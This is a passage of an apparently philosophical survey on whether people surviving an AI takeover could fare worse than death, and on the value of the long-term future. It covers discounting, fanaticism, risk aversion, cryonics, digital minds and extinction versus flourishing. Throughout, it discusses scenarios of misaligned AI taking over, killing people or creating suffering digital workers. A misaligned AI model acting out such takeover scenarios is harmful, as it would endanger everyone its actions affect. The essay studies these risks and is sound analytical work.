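Bostrom uses a common form of discounting, in which the weight given to a year of life falls by a fixed percentage for each year it lies in the future. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as the present one. If a person has a constant annual risk of death m and discounts at a rate ρ, their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (m + ρ) years. At a 3% discount rate, even a life that never ended would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 years.

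This greatly reduces the value of the longest lives. The table applies the formula to the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, assuming quality of life stays the same.

| Annual discount rate | Value of a 40-year life expectancy | Value of a 1,400-year life expectancy | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25 years | 64 years | 61% |
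| 3% | 18 years | 33 years | 44% |
| 5% | 13 years | 20 years | 32% |

Discounting can change the sign of expected welfare only if good and bad lives differ in length, because otherwise it shrinks both by the same factor. Suppose good survival is four times as likely as worse-than-death survival, and life expectancy is 1,400 years in the first case and 40 in the second. Without discounting, expected welfare is negative only if a bad year is more than 140 times as bad as a good year is good. At a 3% discount rate, that threshold falls to about 7. Someone who puts the ratio at ten would therefore get a positive total without discounting and a negative one with it.

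Discounting also affects when people would want superintelligence to be launched. In Bostrom's timing model, discounting favours a later launch if life afterwards would be longer but no better, since the extra centuries count for less. If life afterwards would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person would not want to wait for the improvement.

Gooen gave a reason for selfish people to discount their distant future. People change over time, so someone who cares about their near future because they will still be much the same person may care less about the more distant future. Another participant replied that a superintelligence could probably prevent those changes.

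A year of misery is just as bad for the person living it whether it comes in ten years or ten thousand, even if people care less about their distant selves. A discounted total therefore measures how much a person cares now about what may happen to them, not their expected welfare.

### When the average has no definite value

Without discounting or a limit on lifespan, a person's expected welfare may be undefined. Suppose a person has a 1 in 8 chance of living 8 good years, a 1 in 16 chance of 16 good years, a 1 in 32 chance of 32 good years, and so on without end. They have the same chances of the same numbers of bad years, each as bad as a good year is good. In the remaining 50% of cases, they die immediately.

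Each good outcome adds 1 QALY to the expected value, since 1/8 × 8 = 1, 1/16 × 16 = 1, and so on. Each bad outcome takes away 1. The total is

1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

Pairing the outcomes as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives a total of 0. Taking two good outcomes for every bad one, as (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …, makes the total grow without limit, and taking two bad outcomes for every good one makes it fall without limit. Each arrangement includes every outcome exactly once, because neither the good outcomes nor the bad ones ever run out. The possible futures have no natural order, so none of these totals is the correct one.

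A higher severity ratio does not solve the problem. If each bad outcome subtracted 10 instead of 1, adding eleven good outcomes for every bad one would still make the total grow forever. The average exists if the probability of very long lives falls quickly enough, for example if each doubling in length makes a life a third as likely instead of half as likely. But nobody knows how fast the probabilities fall for lives of a million or a billion years.

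A maximum lifespan also makes the average exist, but the answer may then depend on the maximum. Suppose good lives in the same example can last up to about 4 billion years and bad ones up to about 4 million. There are then ten more good outcomes than bad ones, and expected welfare is 10 QALYs. If the limits are swapped, it is −10 QALYs. The outcomes that determine the sign have a combined probability of about one in 4 million.

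Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, met a related problem when they weighed faster economic growth under AI against the risk of extinction. Under some of their assumptions, the future has infinite value whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, so they mark the comparison as "not defined". Under others, only the future with advanced AI has infinite value, so building it is the better choice unless extinction is certain.

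The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice. Another is imprecise probabilities, which are at least as relevant to AI. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of good survival and can say only that the chance of worse-than-death survival is between 1% and 10%. With a severity ratio of 10 and lifespans of 1,400 years, their expected welfare is between −700 and 560 QALYs. If they have no reason to favour one part of that range, they cannot say whether their expected welfare is positive or negative.

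### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

*Introduction to expected value fanaticism* describes a magical potion that almost certainly kills whoever drinks it, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them and their family and friends a trillion years of happy life. For the drinker alone, that is an expected 1,000 happy years, far more than anyone has left to live. Someone who simply maximised expected value would drink it.

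The same arithmetic works for bad outcomes. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion bad years, each as bad as a good year is good, would outweigh 40 good years that were otherwise almost certain. Beckstead and Thomas discuss both negative and positive cases like this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. If such chances count in full, a person's expected welfare could be negative because of outcomes that will almost certainly never happen.

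*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people should accept such gambles, at least in ethics. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, however small the chance of winning, a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a guaranteed modest benefit.

One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. It seems better still to accept another equally slight reduction in the probability in return for saving vastly more lives. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, can make up for a very slightly lower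 probability. Wilkinson accepts that some people will consider this only a minor drawback.

He considers another argument stronger. One way to avoid fanaticism is to cap total value, so that each additional happy life adds less than the one before. But then the value of saving someone today depends on how many happy lives people have already lived, including in ancient Egypt, and that seems irrelevant. Wilkinson defends this argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

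The Egypt argument is less troubling for someone thinking only about their own future. If one life can be only so good, the value of another year depends on how many good years that person has already had, which many people would find reasonable. Wilkinson uses an example with many separate lives because some people think that one life can contribute only a limited amount of value.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues for ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who takes the same kind of gamble many times, because good and bad luck eventually even out. But people live only once, and not long enough to have much chance of winning a one-in-a-billion gamble. Wilkinson accepts that this looks like a good reason to refuse such gambles when only one's own life is at stake. He finds it less persuasive in ethics, because many people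 make moral decisions and their luck can even out across the group.

An AI takeover would probably happen only once and affect everyone together, so luck would not even out over repeated events or across people. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently if they thought of each decision as part of a long series. That is a good reason to use expected value for everyday choices, but AI takeovers would not come in a long series.

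Ignoring small chances has problems of its own. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who does so will not care if an ignored risk becomes much smaller or its outcome much worse. If the cut-off were one in a million, a person would give equal weight to a one-in-two-million chance of a bad week and the same chance of a bad century.

Ignoring very small probabilities also requires deciding what counts as one outcome, which is hard. A 1% chance of worse-than-death survival could be divided into 100,000 slightly different versions, each with a probability of one in 10 million. Someone who ignored every version would ignore the whole 1%. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for avoiding this kind of mistake either leads back to fanaticism or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

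One reason for a cut-off is that people cannot estimate probabilities with unlimited precision. The philosopher Nick Smith argues that a sensible theory must therefore let them treat a very small probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off itself would need a similar margin of error. If people may ignore anything below the cut-off, they may also ignore anything below twice the cut-off, then three times, and so on until they may ignore everything.

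He also doubts that intuition is a good guide to small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought a 1% chance of permanent harm from an operation was no worse than no risk.

According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney favours permissivism, a position between always accepting such gambles and always refusing them. Permissivism allows a person's preferences to be incomplete, so someone could decline to rank a safe option against a tiny chance of an enormous benefit or harm.

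The dispute matters more for the most extreme forms of worse-than-death survival than for its overall chance. Gooen estimates that chance at 0.16%, or about 1 in 600, and a patient would want to hear about a surgical risk of that size. The chance that such a life would also last a billion years, or be a million times as bad as a good life is good, could be far smaller.

Anyone who ignores the most extreme bad outcomes because they are too unlikely should also ignore equally unlikely good ones. In the earlier example with maximum lifespans, expected welfare was 10 or −10 QALYs depending on which kind of life could last longer. If a person ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million, expected welfare is zero in both cases.

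### Risk aversion

Someone can take the probabilities seriously and still dislike gambling with their life. Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, but also expects to live for billions of years on average, because a small chance of an immensely long life raises the average that much. Jurkovic would still be afraid to press a button that carried a 60% chance of death and a 15% chance of utopia.

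Refusing to press the button can be reasonable. If nothing happens in the other 25% of cases, pressing it is worthwhile only for someone who values the utopia at more than five times the rest of an ordinary life. At a 3% discount rate, billions of years at twice today's quality are worth only about 3.7 times as much as another 40 years of ordinary life, so a person who discounts at that rate should refuse. So should someone who thinks that no life, however long, could be five times as valuable as the one they already expect.

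Economists model risk aversion with a curve where each additional unit of a good thing adds less value than the last. Bostrom applies such a curve to years of life. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life. In his main version, the value of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value different lifespans.

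This lowers the acceptable risk only moderately. Without discounting, and with the quality of life unchanged, the 97% limit for an immediate launch falls to about 93%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the limit falls from 72% to 61%. Bostrom also finds that, in his timing model, risk aversion makes little difference to the level of risk at the best launch time.

Growiec and Prettner find a far larger effect. In their model, a planner who wants what is best for humanity decides whether to let AI take over the economy. If the AI is aligned, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%, but if it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

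| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed a certain ceiling. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. (One sentence in their paper gives the limit at 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion both give 0.28%.)

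Discounting makes certain extinction easier to accept if it comes later. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would choose rapid growth followed by certain extinction if extinction was at least 42 years away. At 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away. But even at a risk aversion of 1, a planner who could not stop AI would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

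The two papers reach different results mainly because they apply risk aversion to different things. Bostrom's curve applies to length and quality of life, and it has no ceiling, so 1,400 years are still worth far more than 40. In Growiec and Prettner's main comparison, AI makes people richer without making them live longer. Once consumption is high, further increases add almost nothing, while extinction takes away everything people already have. They accept that an AI that reduced mortality would make the gamble more attractive.

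Their lowest limits also depend heavily on the consumption level at which they assume life has no value, which they set at just enough to survive. The published limits imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount, which already puts them very close to the ceiling. If people consumed only 50 times the minimum, the same equations would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 9% at a risk aversion of 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 1% at a risk aversion of 2. The limits would still depend heavily on risk aversion.

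Neither paper includes outcomes worse than death, and risk aversion could matter even more for those. Bostrom's main curve does not work for negative totals, but an alternative in his appendix does. On that curve, a good life of 65 discounted QALYs has a value of about 57, and a bad life of −650 has a value of about −3,100. A severity ratio of 10 therefore has the same effect as a ratio of about 54 without risk aversion. If a person has a 50% chance of good survival, the chance of worse-than-death survival that would cancel it out falls from 5% to about 0.9%.

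The person's expected welfare is still positive, since the average is the same as before, but a risk-averse person could dislike the gamble anyway.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve below zero. Bostrom's alternative curve becomes steeper as outcomes get worse, so in the series of ever-longer lives the bad outcomes would outweigh the good ones without limit. Someone might instead think a second thousand years of misery would add less badness than the first. If the curve levels off in both directions, the result is always finite and rare extremes matter much less. Bostrom took his figures from studies of how people value extra years of life, and those studies cannot show which shape is right for lives worse than death.

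### Cryonics as a test case

Cryonics is a similar gamble, but people choose it for themselves. The argument that it is a no-risk bet goes back to Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics. In 1964 he wrote that the likely prize was so large that even a small chance of success was worth taking. Some later supporters compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

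Story objects that someone who is cryopreserved might wake up in what he calls a trap, a life that has permanently stopped being worth living and that they cannot escape. They have little control over this, because the organisation looking after them may not exist by the time anyone can revive them. Whoever revives them might treat them as a source of information about the past without caring about their welfare. His objection does not depend on a particular probability, because any realistic chance of a trap means that cryonics carries some risk.

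Supporters could reply that a society advanced enough to revive people would also be kind enough to treat them well. Story thinks this may be true but that nobody can be sure. Even well-meant rules could trap someone if their makers did not consider a revived person's needs.

The calculation is the same as for surviving an AI takeover. With equal lifespans and a severity ratio of 10, expected welfare after being frozen is negative if more than one in eleven revived people ends up in a trap. The probability of revival, which critics of cryonics often say is very low, does not by itself determine whether the gamble is good or bad.

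Story thinks cryonics might still be a good gamble, but that its supporters need to give reasons for thinking that traps are unlikely. He sets aside dangers that no evidence supports, such as the possibility that the world is a computer simulation whose creators punish people for choosing cryonics. This is different from ignoring outcomes below a fixed probability. Applied to AI, his approach would mean taking a possible cause of worse-than-death survival seriously only if there were some evidence for it.

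His second objection is that waking in the distant future would probably change a person's preferences and goals, as becoming a parent often does. Someone living in 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them. People now may be no better at judging life after superintelligence, which is a reason to distrust precise values assigned to a utopia or a bad survival. Story adds that people can still reasonably choose cryonics out of curiosity about the future.

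None of this gives anyone a reason to harm themselves. Nobody knows the probabilities or has established that expected welfare is negative, and the ordinary reasons for living are as good as they ever were. If these ideas are upsetting, it can help to talk to someone you trust or contact a local crisis line.

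## How the fate of individuals bears on the value of the whole future

The people alive today may be a tiny fraction of all the beings who will ever live, so a future that is good for them could be bad overall, or the reverse. On the impersonal view, the future's value is the total welfare of all these beings, including animals and any machines that can feel. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Earth having a population of 10 billion for another billion years. People would then live a total of 10 billion billion years. If everyone now alive lived for 1,400 years, their total would be about a millionth of that.

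Whether the total is positive matters especially to longtermists, who think improving the very long-run future is a major moral priority. Many of them work to prevent human extinction so that future generations can exist. If those generations and the other beings they affect would have negative welfare on balance, that reason for preventing extinction fails.

### The case that the future is good

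One way to estimate the value of the future is to extrapolate from the present. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that violence has declined, cooperation has grown and most people have more good feelings than bad ones from day to day. Happiness has risen little recently, but they expect societies to spend more on mental health as they solve their more basic problems.

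The result is much less clear once animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people settle other planets and spread animals there. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. The choice matters because there are so many small animals. If there are 100,000 small animals for every person, each with a millionth as many neurons, then together they count as much as a tenth of a person when weighted by neurons. With the square root, each counts as a thousandth of a person, so together they count as much as 100 people.

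Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore rely more on an argument about what powerful agents will want. They compare the preferences of future agents with those that people today would have after long reflection. The two could be parallel, so that future agents value the same things; orthogonal, so that they care about things that seem neutral to people today; or anti-parallel, so that they value exactly what people today would consider bad. There are so many possible preferences that exact opposition would be a strange coincidence. If technology gives agents more power to get what they want, they should create good things on purpose far more often than bad ones.

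Agents could still cause suffering as a side effect, for example by creating huge numbers of digital workers without caring how they felt. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that deliberately creating even a few happy minds could outweigh much of this suffering, since a mind designed to be happy would produce much more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed to work. Suppose future agents use 99% of their resources on workers whose lives are slightly bad, worth −1 per unit of resources, and 1% on minds designed for happiness, worth 1,000 per unit. The average welfare per unit of resources is then 10 − 0.99, or about 9.

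A misaligned AI whose goals had nothing to do with welfare would create the workers but not the happy minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such an AI to settle space too, and they think a future shaped by human values would be better on nearly every moral view. They consider misaligned AI one of the main ways an otherwise good future could go wrong.

### The case that the future is bad

Critics can accept that few agents will want suffering for its own sake, because most of the suffering people cause today is a side effect, as in factory farming. For every person, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions where their lives are probably not worth living.

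Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that factory farming will probably end, because people will care more about animals and because other ways of producing meat will become more efficient. One critic finds this plausible but expects people to repeat the mistake with digital minds, which are even harder to sympathise with than animals. The critic notes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong.

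Wild animals could add much more suffering. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, so their average welfare may be negative. If people took wildlife to other planets or simulated it on computers, they could multiply this suffering. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife would add one Earth's worth of wild animals to the expected total. People might instead use technology to improve wild animals' lives, but many people who care about nature oppose interfering with it.

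Another argument applies the Anna Karenina principle to the future as a whole. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure might be good but not very good, whereas a world containing only intense pain would be terrible. If so, a future in which only some things go right could contain much of the possible bad and little of the possible good. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, because on that view intense pleasure alone would be enough to make a world very good.

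Another critic listed arguments on both sides, weighted each one and combined the weights in several ways. The total was strongly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. The critic warned readers to be very sceptical of these numbers, which come from personal judgement. They are mainly useful for showing that someone can take the optimistic arguments seriously and still not expect a very good future.

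Digital minds could matter more than people and animals combined. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines them as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Respondents also expected the number to grow quickly, with a median estimate that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people.

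They disagreed about whether that welfare would be good or bad. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About 20% expected a negative total. The optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, partly because happy ones could be more productive, and that the minds might be able to change themselves to avoid suffering. The pessimists thought developers would care only about usefulness, users would mistreat the systems, and training might be painful.

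These answers are only weak evidence that the future is good. They cover only the first ten years after digital minds appear, and Caviola and Saad think their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The seven-point scale also can't show how extreme an outcome might be, so someone who expected a mildly good result but feared a small chance of an enormous disaster might still answer 5.

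Pessimists about the future do not have to welcome extinction, because something else might replace humanity. Suppose that a future in which people settle space would be bad, and that after human extinction there is a chance p that other beings would settle it instead. If their future would be x times as bad as the human one, preventing human extinction reduces the expected harm when

x > 1 ÷ p.

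If the chance (p) that others would settle space after human extinction is one in ten, their future would have to be more than ten times as bad as a human one for a pessimist to want to prevent extinction. But a misaligned AI that wiped out humanity would probably settle space itself, so p would be close to 1. A pessimist should then want to prevent extinction by AI if the AI's future would be even slightly worse than a human one. It is not obvious that it would be worse, and one critic tentatively thinks that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans, because humans may want to fill space with more minds and more wildlife.

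### How people and AI minds could fare differently

The two questions count different beings, so any combination of answers is possible. In the next table, there are 1,000 AI minds for every person now alive. The last column adds one person's welfare to that of 1,000 AI minds. The values, in QALYs, are invented.

| Outcome | One person now alive | One AI mind | Total per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
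| Both fare well | 1,400 | 50 | 51,400 |
| People fare well, AI minds suffer | 1,400 | −10 | −8,600 |
| People fare badly, AI minds flourish | −100 | 50 | 49,900 |
| Both fare badly | −100 | −10 | −10,100 |

In every row, the total has the same sign as the welfare of the AI minds, because there are so many AI minds that people's welfare barely changes the total.

AI minds could suffer while people flourished even if no AI system was misaligned. Obedient systems might do all the work in a rich and peaceful society whose members did not know or care that the systems suffered. If this outcome had a 90% chance and the outcome where both people and AI minds fare well had a 10% chance, each living person could be certain of 1,400 good years, but the expected total would still be −2,600 QALYs per living person.

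The reverse could happen after a takeover if a misaligned AI left people in conditions worse than death but created a vast civilisation of AI minds that enjoyed their lives. Each person would have good reason to fear this future, although on the impersonal view it would be almost as good as the best one in the table.

Protecting people can also conflict with protecting AI minds. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents mentioned that developers might harm digital minds by monitoring them or shutting them down for safety, and that rules to protect AI welfare might make dangerous systems harder to control. Others pointed out that a well-aligned system would need less coercion, which could benefit both people and digital minds.

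### Whether misaligned AI could have valuable lives

Many longtermists treat a takeover by misaligned AI as if it left a future with almost no value. One writer on the effective altruism movement's online forum disputes this from the standpoint of total utilitarianism, which counts the welfare of every being equally, whatever it is and whatever it wants. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems can get what they want whether or not they want the same things as people. If they enjoy it, their enjoyment counts.
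2. Sophisticated AI systems may well be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm.
3. AI systems that learn from human writing will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if their goals are not quite the ones developers intended.
4. Aligned AI systems would not necessarily fill the universe with happy minds either. They would mostly provide people with more of what they buy now, and few people want to create as many happy beings as possible.

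The writer concludes that aligning AI is roughly neutral on this view, because there is no clear reason to expect more or less happiness from misaligned systems than from aligned ones.

A strange goal would not by itself make an AI's life worthless. A person can get satisfaction from owning an expensive watch, and an AI might get it from making paperclips. Paul Christiano, who expects many people to survive an AI takeover, is more doubtful about the value of the future that would follow. He thinks people sympathise with AI because they compare it to their children, when they could just as well compare it to the companies they create. An automated drinks company that spread through space to maximise its profits would not obviously be a worthy successor to humanity.

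A commenter suggested that many people assume misaligned AI would not be conscious because they think of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, which a very capable AI could have without consciousness, joy or friendship. The commenter expected this view to be wrong, but thought that AI minds, if they were conscious, would spend most of their time working. Their welfare would then depend less on whether they got what they wanted than on what the work felt like, and fear or stress might be useful in a worker.

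The fourth step is also open to challenge, because an aligned future could be much better than a misaligned one if people who want to create happy minds controlled even a small share of resources. As in the earlier example, the happy minds they created with 1% of all resources could outweigh everything else. But an AI that had learned human values imperfectly might also devote a small share to creating happy minds, so the advantage of an aligned future is uncertain.

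Others argue that total utilitarians should support alignment because people who remain in control can still choose to create more AI minds if they discover that those minds have better lives, whereas people who lose control cannot take it back. The writer answers that this is an advantage only if people would choose well, which is one of the points in dispute.

These replies make it doubtful that alignment is neutral, but they do not justify assigning every takeover a value of zero on the impersonal view. The dispute hardly matters for someone asking about their own prospects, because a person killed by a flourishing AI civilisation has the same welfare afterwards as a person killed by an unconscious machine.

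### What carries over from one question to the other

The argument that agents aim for good outcomes and cause bad ones by accident supports the view that a person's expected welfare and the expected value of the whole future are both positive. Gooen applied a version of it to individuals, suggesting that an AI that kept people alive would most likely want them to be happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument about all future minds.

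The argument from AI indifference is weaker for the future as a whole, because indifference has different effects on people and on digital minds. An indifferent AI would have little use for living people, so most of them would die. But it might find digital workers very useful and create trillions of them without considering how they felt. Their welfare could be positive, negative or zero, and nobody knows which is most likely.

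The argument that people would simply die implies that each person's welfare after a takeover would be close to zero, which is reassuring to someone who fears a life worse than death. But on the impersonal view, those deaths could prevent an enormous amount of good. If everyone died, no AI mind had any experiences, and the alternative was the best outcome in the table, each person would lose 1,400 QALYs, but the total loss would be 51,400 QALYs per person.

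The number of minds affects the total as length of life affects one person's expected welfare. More minds make a good future better and a bad future worse, and the number can affect the sign of the total if it differs between good and bad futures. If AI systems created ten times as many minds when they were careless as when they were kind, careless futures would get ten times the weight.

A severity ratio of 10 could be reasonable for a person alive today but too high for an artificial mind, if Shulman is right that designers of new minds need not copy the human imbalance between pain and pleasure. Views on which no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering still apply to both people and artificial minds, and they make the impersonal total negative in nearly any large future.

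### Whether extinction caused by AI would be bad

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people, but philosophers disagree about whether the deaths would be the only bad thing about it. Separating the process of dying out from the state of the world afterwards helps clarify what someone thinks.

Suppose a superintelligent AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. Humanity would disappear over about 120 years without any violence. Some philosophers see nothing bad in this, because nobody would die early or against their will. Others think it would be a huge loss. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime imaginable. A third group thinks the world would be better without people, because of the suffering in human lives or the damage people do to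 nature, but nearly all of them reject killing people to achieve this.

The second group includes more than the longtermists who add up future welfare. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses recent arguments that humanity's existence has a value of its own, in addition to the welfare of future lives. Other people think extinction would be bad because it would end art, science and shared projects that each generation hands on to the next. An AI civilisation might continue some of these and abandon others.

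Derek Parfit thought most of the loss from human extinction would be the loss of the future. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would expect the opposite. His reason was that only the second war ends human history. Pettigrew calculates that humanity would lose just under 8,000 billion years of life in the first war if the survivors took up to a thousand years to rebuild the population. It would lose more than a million times as much in the second.

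Whether Parfit's argument applies to AI depends on who counts as humanity's successor. Some longtermists define humanity as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. An AI that killed every person and carried on indefinitely would not have caused human extinction by that definition. People who say they want to prevent human extinction might therefore disagree about whether this outcome counts as extinction.

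The case for preventing extinction does not depend on the impersonal view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives no weight to people who do not exist yet, but still counts extinction as an enormous harm because the 7.6 billion people alive when it was written would die early. On that basis, even fairly small reductions in the risk could be worth paying for. We therefore have a strong reason to stop AI from killing everyone, even if we are uncertain about the value of the distant future.

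### Preventing extinction or improving the future

Someone who wants the future to go well can try to make human survival more likely, or try to improve the futures in which people survive. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) compares these aims by multiplying two numbers. The first, Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all future value. The second, Flourishing, is how good the future would be without such a catastrophe, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

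*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in which Surviving, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is 80%, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best possible. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

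MacAskill gives another reason to favour Flourishing. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly coordinated, so if someone rescues it, its future may be worse than average. He also thinks fewer people work on Flourishing, because most people have selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. His main doubt is whether anyone can reliably improve the distant future, so he concludes only that the two aims have similar priority.

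The comparison assumes that failing to survive leaves a future worth about zero. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value as a failure to survive, and MacAskill includes takeover by misaligned AI in this category. If failed futures could have substantial positive or negative value, the gain from preventing them would change. The table keeps MacAskill's 80% and 10% but varies the average value of a failed future.

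| Average value of a failed future | Gain from preventing all failures |
|---|---|
| 10% of the best possible | 0 points |
| 5% | 1 point |
| 0 | 2 points |
| −10% | 4 points |
| −100% | 22 points |

On the impersonal view, preventing a takeover gains nothing if the misaligned AI systems' lives would be as good overall as the average human future. If takeovers would cause suffering on a very large scale, preventing them is worth many times as much as MacAskill's example suggests. The gain would be negative if surviving futures were bad on average. For example, with Flourishing at −5% and failed futures worth zero, removing all risk of catastrophe would lower the expected value by 1 point.

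Some surviving futures could be bad even if the average one is good, and preventing the bad ones may be especially valuable. Suppose nine in ten surviving futures are worth 20% of the best possible future and one in ten is worth −80%. The average is still 10%, but raising only the bad ones to zero would add 6.4 points, more than three times the gain from removing all risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's essays mostly concern making good futures better, but he thinks preventing s-risks could be the top priority for people with certain values.

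In March 2025, users of the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, debated and voted on whether extra work should go to reducing the chance of "our extinction" or to increasing the value of futures where "we survive" (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). The organisers used "our" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so most work on AI takeover counted as improving the future, since the AI would survive. Some participants ignored this definition because they found it too far from the ordinary meaning.

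The definition also made extinction seem much less likely. One participant put the chance of all such life disappearing this century at around 1%. Another thought that even human extinction would follow only about one in three takeovers.

Several people who voted for preventing extinction agreed that improving the future was more important but doubted that anyone knew how to do it. A post listed under *Existential Choices Debate Week* has this doubt as its title. Preventing extinction has a lasting effect because extinction is permanent, whereas later events could undo an attempt to improve people's values. One participant added that visions of a good society that seemed harmless a century ago often look bad now, and was reluctant to shape the future beyond making sure it exists.

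One participant likened preventing extinction to multiplying the value of the future by a larger number, which helps only if that value is positive. MacAskill responds to the worry about imposing today's values by recommending work that leaves many possibilities open. His examples include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values that they can reflect on, and deciding how to govern space and what rights digital minds should have.

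Some longtermists think that uncertainty about the future's value is a reason to favour survival, because wiser descendants could decide later whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find only a small benefit here. When they assumed that the value of the future was probably between −0.9 and 0.9 units, the option to decide later was worth 0.07 units. The benefit is small because the people most likely to stop a bad expansion would have made it go fairly well anyway, and a misaligned AI or a cruel government would not stop.

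People can sometimes reduce one danger only by increasing another. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues for judging each risk alongside other risks and other uses of the same effort. Alignment, for example, could prevent human extinction while making a near miss more likely. Work that makes survivors' lives better, such as reducing spite in AI systems, avoids this conflict.

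The choice between speed and caution depends on the same values. The writer who thinks alignment may be neutral for total utilitarians considers it clearly valuable for anyone who cares about people alive today. But that writer would support a long delay to AI only to preserve the human species, since people alive today would lose years of better medicine and greater wealth. Bostrom's person-affecting models support a similar preference for short delays, as long as people are very unlikely to survive in a state worse than death.

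### Risk aversion and the value of survival

Pettigrew argues that efforts to secure a long and happy future may also make a long and miserable one more likely, because they can make the future long without making it happy. A risk-averse longtermist, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, could then conclude that it would be better for humanity to end.

Pettigrew first rejects the rule that people should always maximise expected value. He imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species rather than 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

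He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person might square the chance. The second reserve is then worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 species, so Sheila should choose the first.

Pettigrew applies the theory to a choice between doing nothing and giving to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long, happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The changes in probability in the next table are Pettigrew's, in units of some tiny probability, but the values and present chances are invented.

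| Future | Value | Present chance | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 5% | +3 | −2 |
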